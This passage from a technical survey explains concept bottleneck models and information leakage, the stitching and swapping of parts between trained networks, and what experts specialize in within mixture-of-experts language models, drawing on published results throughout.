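A concept bottleneck model has only two modules, and the names apply to the values passed between them. The first module, g, turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts, and the second, f, predicts a label y from those scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one model that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and another that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and see how the grade changes.

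Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two modules. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from their true values. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions while g stays fixed. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The first term is the loss on the label, and the second is the loss on each concept j, whose true value is cⱼ. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss disappears and the model becomes an ordinary network trained end to end. As λ grows very large, the label has almost no influence on g, and the result approaches sequential training.

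| Training | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error in grade (0 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| No concept loss | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the bottleneck. The average concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4% for all three methods, so joint training didn't seem to make the concept predictions worse.

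The results of the overwriting test were less reassuring. Correcting two concepts usually lowered the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. The best λ for birds was also 0.01, so a value that works for one task can be far too low for another. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, the independent model had the lowest error, presumably because its f had been trained on true concept values.

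### How a score can carry more than its name

If replacing the scores with the true concepts makes the prediction worse, then f must have been using something else in the scores. This is called leakage, where an interface carries information that its labels do not describe.

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a model that used only this concept could do no better than give each bird a probability of one half. If the label loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

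Suppose g outputs 0.71 for crows and 0.74 for ravens. If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is right every time. But f can put a cutoff at 0.725 and name the species every time, which brings the label loss close to zero.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. It is 0.34 for a score of 0.71 and 0.30 for a score of 0.74. Compared with giving both birds 0.74, the code raises the average concept loss by about 0.02 and lowers the label loss by up to 0.69. With that full reduction, the total loss falls unless λ is above about 33, and a smaller gap between the scores would add even less to the concept loss. In the example of the two multipliers, a second loss fixed the first module's weight because only one value satisfied it, but with a yes-or-no concept, people read a range of scores the same way.

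The example also shows why overwriting can fail. If an expert enters 1 for "black wings" for either bird, the value is above the cutoff, so f will classify every crow as a raven.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the knee models. They trained each model with just one of the ten concepts and compared it with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts, so a single score carried nearly all the information the model needed, whichever concept it was named after.

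Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent models did about as well as the predictor given the true concept, because g is not trained to encode the label. However, the sequential models had slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts.

### Leakage without a gradient

In sequential training, no gradient from the label reaches g, as if there were a stop-gradient between the modules. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores, which can take any value in a range, can still leak information.

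One experiment used a task where the concepts should have been useless. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the images contained no fours or fives. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so f should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

A soft score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The scores for "is a 4" roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Module g was not trained to help with the second task, but its scores contained information beyond a yes or no, which f learned to use.

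In another experiment, accuracy could reach 74.5% using the true concepts. A sequential model reached 95.9% when g's scores could take any value, and 89.5% when a function squashed them to between 0 and 1. The form of the interface therefore affects leakage even with the same training method.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) still recommends sequential training to mitigate leakage. Sequential training does remove the incentive for g to encode the label, but a builder who blocks the gradient this way still has to check what information g passes on.

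### Measuring leakage

The evidence from 2021 came mostly from tasks that researchers designed to expose leakage. Since then, several groups have worked on ways to measure leakage in models in general. Accuracy is a poor measure of it, because a leaking model can predict both the concepts and the label well. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure based on information theory, but tested it mainly on synthetic data.

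Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested theirs more widely. For each concept they calculate

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here I(ĉ; y) is the mutual information between the predicted score and the label, I(c; y) is the same for the true concept, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. For the crows and ravens, the true concept contains no information about the species, while the score is enough to identify it with certainty, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A second measure makes the same comparison for the information one concept's score contains about other concepts.

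Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers inserted the true concepts, the λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy, while the λ = 0.01 model lost 67 percentage points. The leakage measures clearly separated the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is informative but cannot replace the overwriting test.

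Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and values above about 10 made the label harder to learn. The minimum leakage was higher in models that passed unsquashed scores. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts the task needed, and in seven of nine when f was too simple to compute the label from the concepts. In both cases, g's scores compensated for something the designer had left out.

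A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of synthetic benchmarks, reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, from one training run each. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the information it uses doesn't have to pass through the concepts.

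### Hard concepts, side channels and a defence of leakage

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round the concept scores, so that 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these rounded, or "hard", concepts as an improvised limit on how much information can pass. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in hard models on any of their data.

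Rounding alone would not guarantee this. Twenty-two yes-or-no concepts can distinguish about four million cases, so a jointly trained g could still encode one of 200 species by getting a few concepts wrong. The hard models that Parisini and colleagues tested avoid this problem because their g is never trained on the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that hard concepts solve the problem. They created 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images, and found that the hard values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the near-zero leakage scores, because CTL counts only the information a concept score adds beyond the true concept, and here the true concepts were themselves informative. But it does show that a long list of harmless-looking labels can reveal a lot.

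Hard concepts also reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. On a set of skin lesion images, a predictor given the true concepts was 99.9% accurate with the full list and 84.0% accurate after Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts.

A side channel, which passes extra unlabelled numbers to f, can supply what is missing. It is meant to keep the named scores free of other information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. They named two of the concepts and left one extra number for the third. That number didn't reliably represent the missing concept, and the named scores still carried information about it. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out another problem: if the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, overwriting the bone spur score does not remove that information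 from the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign and that real tasks often need it, because a complete list of concepts is rarely available. The proposed remedy is an additional loss,

L_Y(f(g(x) with the true concepts inserted), y),

which trains f to make good predictions after somebody has overwritten every concept. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 unlabelled numbers and gave this loss a large weight. The model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without a side channel. It predicted the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the independent model. Two independent models with different random starting points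 shared about 4.5.

This is good evidence that a leaking model can still use its concepts properly, but much weaker evidence about what else the model uses. Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance after overwriting does not rule out leakage, and can even depend on it. They studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with one vector for "yes" and another for "no". Overwriting a concept selects one of the two. On two of five datasets, the vector that matched the truth contained more information about the label than the other. An expert's correction could then improve the prediction partly by selecting the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept meant.

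The disagreement is partly about what a bottleneck is for. Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer a model that doesn't leak if it explains no more and makes many more mistakes. Parisini and colleagues advise that if the available concepts can't predict the label, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model. A doctor who wants accurate grades and useful corrections might reasonably choose the leaking model. Someone who needs to know what information can pass between components has a stronger reason to avoid it, because 500 unlabelled numbers don't usefully limit that information. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading patterns in its data, but doesn't address this concern because it applies to neural networks in general.

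## Swapping parts between trained networks

Overwriting a concept score tests whether the second module can use a correct value in place of the one the first module produced. A harsher test replaces the first module itself. An experimenter trains two networks of the same design, cuts both at the same layer, and joins the lower half of one to the upper half of the other. Each half worked well in its original network, so the loss of accuracy measures how much the halves had co-adapted. The two multipliers would fail this test, and so do ordinary image classifiers. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2021) reports 10.6% accuracy after exchanging the halves of two separately trained classifiers, about what guessing would give.

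A failure this complete can have a trivial cause. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that the exchange would fail even between two networks identical except for the order of their neurons, because the upper half would receive all the right numbers in the wrong places.

### Co-adaptation and dropout

The term "co-adaptation" goes back to work on a different problem, overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and poorly on new data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues blamed overfitting on units that help only in combination with several specific other units. Their remedy, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with probability ½ every time the network processes a training example. After training, all the units stay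 on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate.

Suppose two units add their outputs, and the sum should be 1. Outputs of 5 and −4 give the correct sum when both units are present. If dropout removes each unit independently half the time, the sum is 1, 5, −4 or 0 with equal probability, and the average squared error is 10.5. If each unit outputs ⅔ instead, the average squared error is ⅓. Dropout therefore favours units that are useful by themselves over units that cancel each other's errors.

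On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type was 160 errors. Dropout, with a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130, and randomly removing input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. The features in the first layer also became simpler and looked more like pen strokes.

Hinton and colleagues didn't swap parts between networks, and there is little reason to think dropout would make swapping possible. Dropout treats all the units in a layer alike, so two networks trained with it can still represent the same feature in different units. It also leaves about half of every layer switched on, so a module can still depend on its neighbour as a whole, though not on any one unit in it.

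### Training a new partner

The exchange is a fairer test if the upper half can adjust. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each group. They then froze the first n layers of a network, reset the remaining layers to random weights, and retrained those layers on the same 500 classes.

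With one or two copied layers frozen, the network did as well as the original. It did worse with three to six frozen, especially at four and five, but with six or seven its accuracy was almost back to the original level. When the copied layers could also learn, the drop disappeared however many layers were copied.

Each frozen lower half had a good upper half, the one the experimenters had discarded. Gradient descent had found it when all the layers trained together, but could not find an equally good one when the lower layers stayed fixed. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to "fragile co-adapted features" in neighbouring layers. Their experiment measures how hard it is to train a new upper half, not how much performance drops when parts are swapped without retraining.

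Layers trained on one set of classes may also be less useful for another set. To separate this effect from co-adaptation, the researchers froze layers from the network trained on one group of classes and trained new upper layers on the other group. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. From the third to the fifth, most of the drop in accuracy also appeared without any change of task, so co-adaptation explained it. At the sixth and seventh, most of the drop came from features that were too specific to the original classes. Without the first experiment, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole drop to the change of task.

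These networks used dropout only in the sixth and seventh layers, and accuracy fell most at cuts between layers without it. This fits the idea that dropout reduces co-adaptation. However, Yosinski and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that there is less to relearn near the output. They did not compare networks with and without dropout, and they had few runs for each cut because training one network took nine and a half days.

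Freezing the first multiplier in the earlier example did not hurt performance, but freezing the middle of an image network did, possibly because the image layers had been trained alongside other layers that were no longer there. In *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020) trained the first module without the second. Its loss takes pairs of examples from different classes and measures how similar they will be after the second module's fixed nonlinear function. This similarity does not depend on the second module's weights, so the first module can finish training before the second one starts. On two small image datasets, accuracy was comparable to that of end-to-end training. On one of them, the second module reached 94.88% with only ten labelled images, compared with 94.93% with all 50,000, so it had very little left to do. The paper's proof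 that separate training does no worse covers a simple second module that is linear after its fixed function, so it would not settle what happens when both modules do substantial work.

### Joining two trained halves

Stitching keeps both halves frozen and trains only a small layer between them. Let B_lower be the lower half of one network, A_upper the upper half of the other, and s the stitching layer. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

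minₛ L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A),

which is the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the intact network A. In convolutional networks, their s applies the same linear map at every position in the image. It can reorder, rescale and mix features, but it is too simple to do much image recognition by itself. If the two lower halves differ only by an invertible linear function, s only has to undo that function. For the drifted multipliers, s would multiply by about 0.72, which brings 8.3 back to 6.

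The networks that could not exchange halves directly could be stitched together with little added error. For several architectures trained from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stitching at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching a network trained without labels to one trained with labels added up to 5 points. When the lower half came from an untrained network, the added error was large, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer alone could not account for the low error in the other cases.

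Stitching sometimes even improved a network. A lower half trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of an upper half trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn similar internal representations. On this reading, separately trained halves hold much the same information in different codes, and a direct exchange fails mostly because the codes don't match.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the drop that Yosinski and colleagues found in the middle layers, because they retrained the upper half from scratch, while a stitched upper half is already trained. The two teams also mostly used different architectures.

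The conclusion about similar representations is less secure than the accuracy figures. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Task loss matching, the method that Bansal and colleagues used, trains s to make the final answer correct. Direct matching ignores the answer and minimizes

‖s(B_lower(x)) − A_lower(x)‖,

so that the upper half receives something close to what its own lower half would have produced.

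*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gave both methods an easy test by stitching layers of a network to other layers of the same network and checking whether each layer was rated most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time. Task loss matching passed only 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer. It could also join layers that were very far apart, which should have been doing different things.

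Their explanation is that task loss matching finds any inputs that make the upper half give the right answer, including inputs unlike those it received in training. A low stitching penalty would then show that one half can drive the other, but not that it supplies the same information in the same form. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a working system, but it should matter to someone who inspected the upper half on its usual inputs, because they would have learned little about how it handles unusual ones.

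### Training parts to fit

Stitching also requires training a new layer for every combination. Gygli and colleagues wanted parts that would work together without one. They divided each network into a feature extractor and a head, which turns the features into an answer. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, a similar dataset with nine of the same classes.

They tried three ways to make the parts compatible. The simplest starts both networks from identical weights. The other two add a second head, which both feature extractors share during training. In one version, the shared head predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, it recognizes the nine common classes. Each network keeps its own main head, but its features must also work with the shared head, which limits how far the two networks' features can diverge.

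| Training method | Accuracy after exchanging heads |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Identical starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared head for common classes | 65.8% |
| All three | 76.7% |
| No exchange (for comparison) | 85.6% |

The networks lost no accuracy on their original tasks, scoring 86.3% with all three methods when each used its own head. Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the difference between the datasets, because several combinations of the methods closed the gap completely when both networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

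Features could be compatible without being the same. The rotation head produced more strongly correlated features than the common-class head (0.38 compared with 0.19) but lower accuracy after the exchange. Accuracy depended on whether a head could use the features, which correlation measures only roughly.

Accuracy with the shared rotation head fell from 50.1% to 19.7% when the two networks started from different pretrained weights instead of different random ones, apparently because a shared head has trouble aligning networks that have already settled on different codes. The networks don't have to train at the same time, however. Gygli and colleagues trained one network first, froze the shared heads, and trained the second network against them. With all three methods, accuracy after the exchange was 72.7%, only four points lower than with simultaneous training. A builder could therefore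 publish a frozen head as a standard for later parts to meet.

### A vocabulary as the interface

The shared heads make two codes compatible without specifying the code. In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) chose the code themselves. They worked on translation and speech recognition, where an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output text. Normally the encoder passes the decoder vectors whose individual numbers have no set meaning. In LegoNN, it passes a sequence of probability distributions over a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. At one position, for example, it might give "house" 70% and "home" 20%.

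An added loss trains the encoder to make these distributions match the correct output text. Because the text doesn't say which position should produce which word, the loss (called CTC) adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line them up in order. The total loss is

L = L_decoder + L_CTC.

The encoder learns to produce a rough translation, which the decoder turns into fluent text. In English-to-German translation, the encoder alone scored 18.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the full system scored 27.5. An ordinary system scored 28.3, so the interface lowered the score by 0.8 points. In speech recognition, the interface hardly reduced performance.

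The most informative test removed the added loss and kept the rest of the design. Dalmia and colleagues then replaced the encoder with one from another training run:

| Translation system | BLEU with original encoder | BLEU with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the interface loss | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Without the interface loss | 29.2 | 0.0 |

As with the two multipliers, testing the output before the swap would not have revealed the problem. Without the interface loss, the system still passed probabilities over a list of the same length, but nothing tied each entry to a particular word, so each training run could use the entries differently.

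In these systems, the decoder's gradient flowed into the encoder. Dalmia and colleagues also built a decoder that receives only a ranked list of likely words at each position, which blocks the gradient. This decoder did slightly better when parts were swapped within a task but worse when it was reused for a new task. Parts can evidently be exchangeable without a stop-gradient if the interface has a strong enough loss of its own.

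The decoders also worked in systems they had not been trained in. A decoder from a German-to-English system, joined to a new Romanian encoder without further training, scored 35.0, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary Romanian-to-English system. The decoder probably benefited from the much larger German dataset. The same kind of decoder, attached to a speech encoder, got 18.4% of the words wrong, the same as an ordinary speech system. Speech takes up many more positions than text, so the encoders include a component that adjusts the length of their output.

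Fine-tuning the joined systems end to end improved them further, reducing word errors in the speech system from 18.4% to 16.1%. But the exchange tests used modules from before this step, and if fine-tuning uses only the final loss, the encoder can start to drift from the vocabulary again.

### Exchangeable parts and specialized parts

Exchangeability and specialization are easy to confuse because joint training can damage both. When Gygli and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, the parts became perfectly exchangeable, but neither part was specialized, since every image of every class passed through both. A mixture of experts in which all the experts had learned the same thing would be an even clearer case, because the experts would be interchangeable and none would have a specialty.

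A module can also be specialized without being interchangeable between networks. Suppose a network for the two-digit task has two modules that each recognize one digit and ignore the other. Reordering one module's output neurons and rewiring the next layer to match doesn't change the network's behavior, and ablating either module still removes only the ability to recognize its own digit. But the reordered module no longer works in a copy of the original network.

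The two problems also need different remedies. If a part does its job but uses an unfamiliar code, a stitching layer may be enough to make it fit. If an encoder has taken over some of the decoder's work, translating its output into another code doesn't move that work back to the decoder. A good fit also doesn't show that a part is narrowly specialized, because an exchange test measures performance only on the task the experimenter chose. Putting a separately tuned expert back into a language model has the same limitation as a test.

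## What experts in language models specialize in

The "find" module in a question-answering network has a named job, so experimenters could check whether it did it. Developers identify the experts in a language model only by number, train them together with the rest of the model to predict the next token, and accept whatever division of labour results. Researchers then have to work out what each expert does, and so far they disagree.

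### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

An ordinary transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of the single one. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model called Mixtral that has 32 such layers with eight experts each. A token arrives at a layer as a vector h, its hidden state, and the layer processes it in four steps:

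1. The router multiplies h by a matrix of weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores (two in Mixtral) and discards the others.
3. A softmax function turns the remaining scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process h, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two experts get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then

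0.73 E₁(h) + 0.27 E₂(h).

Experts that are not selected for a token do no computation, which is the main advantage of the mixture-of-experts design. Mixtral has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token.

The router selects experts separately at every layer, so expert 3 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 3 in the next. Mixtral has 256 experts in total, eight in each of its 32 layers. None of them is a self-contained model, because all tokens pass through the same attention layers.

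Many newer models have more but smaller experts. Some also have shared experts, which process every token without routing. For instance, *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 64 or 160 ordinary experts and four shared ones per layer.

### The load-balancing loss

If nothing prevents it, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, for the same self-reinforcing reasons as in small networks. This is also inefficient, because developers often put experts on different processors, and an overworked processor holds up the others. They therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

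L = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i before it discards any scores. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, it has no useful gradient. The gradient goes through Pᵢ instead, and it lowers the probability most for the experts that receive the most tokens.

The effect of this loss depends on which tokens the developers count together. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 1, and a batch contains four equally long documents: a computer program, a contract, a poem and a medical report. The router sends each document to a different expert, with probability 1 for every token. Over the whole batch, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼, so the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, the same as for even routing. But if the developers calculate the loss within each document and then average,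 each document has one expert with f = P = 1, so the loss is 4, the highest possible value.

| Calculation | Each document has its own expert | Each document uses all four experts equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over all four documents together | 1 | 1 |
| Within each document, then averaged | 4 | 1 |

The first calculation permits perfect specialization by document, while the second gives it the worst score and pushes the router to spread each document over more experts. Dividing the contract evenly between two experts would lower its loss from 4 to 2, and using all four equally would lower it to 1.

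Qiu and colleagues point out that most training software does something close to the second calculation. It divides a large batch among many processors, and each processor balances its own micro-batch of a few documents, often all from one domain. They compared this with pooling the counts fᵢ from the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics, but with pooled counts, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The models trained with pooled counts also predicted text better, with perplexity falling from 5.78 to 5.60 in a model with 15 billion weights.

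Pooling makes the counts cover more tokens and more varied ones. To find out which helped, Qiu and colleagues calculated fᵢ from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. In their smallest model, this gave a perplexity of 8.04, the same as full pooling, compared with 8.17 for micro-batches, so the improvement evidently came from the variety of the tokens. When experts ignore the topic of a text, the cause may therefore be a detail of the training software rather than a general property of language or mixtures of experts.

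### Topics, words and languages

Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts specialize by topic. They ran different parts of the Pile, a large text collection, through the model and counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The proportions were very similar for scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a collection of artificially generated mathematics problems had different proportions, and the difference was slight.

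The clearer patterns concerned the form of the text. Occurrences of the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and the spaces that indent code often shared an expert too. Neighbouring tokens also tended to go to the same expert. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choices.

Mixtral's weak specialization may not be typical. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes it to "sparse upcycling", in which developers make the experts by copying parts of an already trained model. Experts that start as copies are less likely to become different from one another.

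*OpenMoE* (2024) tested a single model for expert specialization using several sets of categories. It found no significant specialization by domain or by programming language, even for rare languages such as Assembly. Specialization by human language was relatively clear, and specialization by individual token was very strong, with certain tokens going to the same few experts whatever the context. Whether a model's experts appear to specialize can therefore depend on the categories used.

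In more recent models, context has more influence on routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text, and gave both to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. The first layer used mostly the same experts for the word in both texts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This makes sense, because a hidden state starts out representing little more than the token itself, and attention adds context as it passes through the layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's experts ignored context because the model had not trained long enough.

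*OLMoE* (2024) introduced a model of the same name, with 64 experts per layer and eight active at a time, and released copies from different stages of training. After 40% of training, up to about 80% of the router's choices already matched its final ones, compared with 12.5% for random choices. So the division of labour was largely settled early, although the experts kept learning. OLMoE has since become a standard counterexample to Mixtral, because texts from different domains use markedly different sets of its experts.

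The routing rule also affects specialization. *ReMoE* (2024) compared two small models with eight experts per layer. In the standard model, most experts received roughly the same proportion of tokens from each of six kinds of text. The other model's rule let the number of active experts vary, and one expert in its middle layer received more than half of the tokens from scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site, and far fewer from ordinary prose.

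### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied groups of experts in OLMoE and two other models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They combined the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as physics and law. For each domain, they listed the experts in each model with the highest average routing weight on its questions.

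They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average across pairs of domains was about 0.87 in all three models, so the lists were nearly identical.

They then identified what they call the standing committee, the experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of the domains and whose rank is high and stable. In the layers they describe in detail, the committee had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5%, leaving an average of about 0.5% for each of the others. This model also has two shared experts, which are meant to handle the common work so that the remaining experts can specialize, but a core of generalists still formed among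 the remaining experts.

Committee members often received words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", whatever the domain. Technical terms were scattered across other experts.

However, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question unless they said otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way in every subject, so a router could easily send the ends of law and chemistry questions to the same experts even if it routes the earlier words differently. The load-balancing loss is another reason for caution, because if the developers balanced the experts over ordinary text, four of them are unlikely to receive 70% of the weight everywhere.

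Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found something similar in gpt-oss-20b. In late layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model was reading them, but the routing diverged once the model began to write its answer. Removing the standard chat formatting around the texts reduced the overlap. The committee therefore probably results partly from where the routing was measured, though the pattern in the common words suggests that some of it is real.

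### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also propose an explanation for specialization. If P is the router's matrix of weights, the scores for token i are Phᵢ. The scores of two tokens then differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ), and

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

The double bars around a vector stand for its length, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state must therefore get nearly the same scores, and they will go to the same experts unless some scores are almost tied. The paper proves a more precise version that focuses on the directions in which hidden states vary most. Its measurements on five models fit the prediction.

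Similar expert use doesn't imply similar hidden states. Mixtral's router reduces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to eight scores, so very different hidden states can get the same scores. The paper's summary calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but its plots show dissimilar states with similar scores.

On this account, mathematical texts use different experts on average than ordinary web pages do because their hidden states are different. Experts can therefore specialize by topic even if the router doesn't explicitly sort texts by topic.

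The same approach may explain why balancing within small batches harms specialization. Write each hidden state as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ,

where μ is what all the tokens in the batch have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The scores are then Pμ + Pξᵢ. If Pμ favours certain experts, it favours them for every token, and the load becomes uneven. For a simplified load-balancing loss, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a router close to the minimum must have a Pμ that adds nearly the same number to every expert's score, which doesn't affect the choice. The router, in other words, learns to ignore whatever the tokens have in common. In a small batch of contracts, that presumably includes the fact that they are all about law. The proof assumes that the scores are small, and the team did not train models to test it.

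Routing is hard to interpret even when we know that it follows hidden states. In another experiment, the team ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the router's selections. These lists overlapped by about 60% for solutions to the same question by different writers, and by about as much for solutions to different questions by the same writer. The overlap was much higher only when both the writer and the question were the same. Differences between the models' writing therefore affected the routing about as much as differences between the questions did.

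### One job or many unrelated ones

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) observe that text contains far more narrow subjects, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle many of them. They argue that each expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains, which they call superposed specialization. A medical specialist, by contrast, would handle related micro-domains such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

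There are two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated subjects. Unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. A load-balancing loss over small batches also pushes related tokens toward different experts.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a hidden state with a few features out of tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

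Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 in one cluster, while randomly chosen features would fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters on average. The features were therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they covered far more than a single domain. For example, one expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" (instructions in program code) and "spices and herbs".

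Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes chemical terms from fragments such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to descriptions of Iranian provinces and districts.

To get each description, the team showed a language model 20 passages in which the expert made an especially large contribution. A second language model then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the expert, as exactly half of them did. For most experts, these judgments had an F1 score above 0.8.

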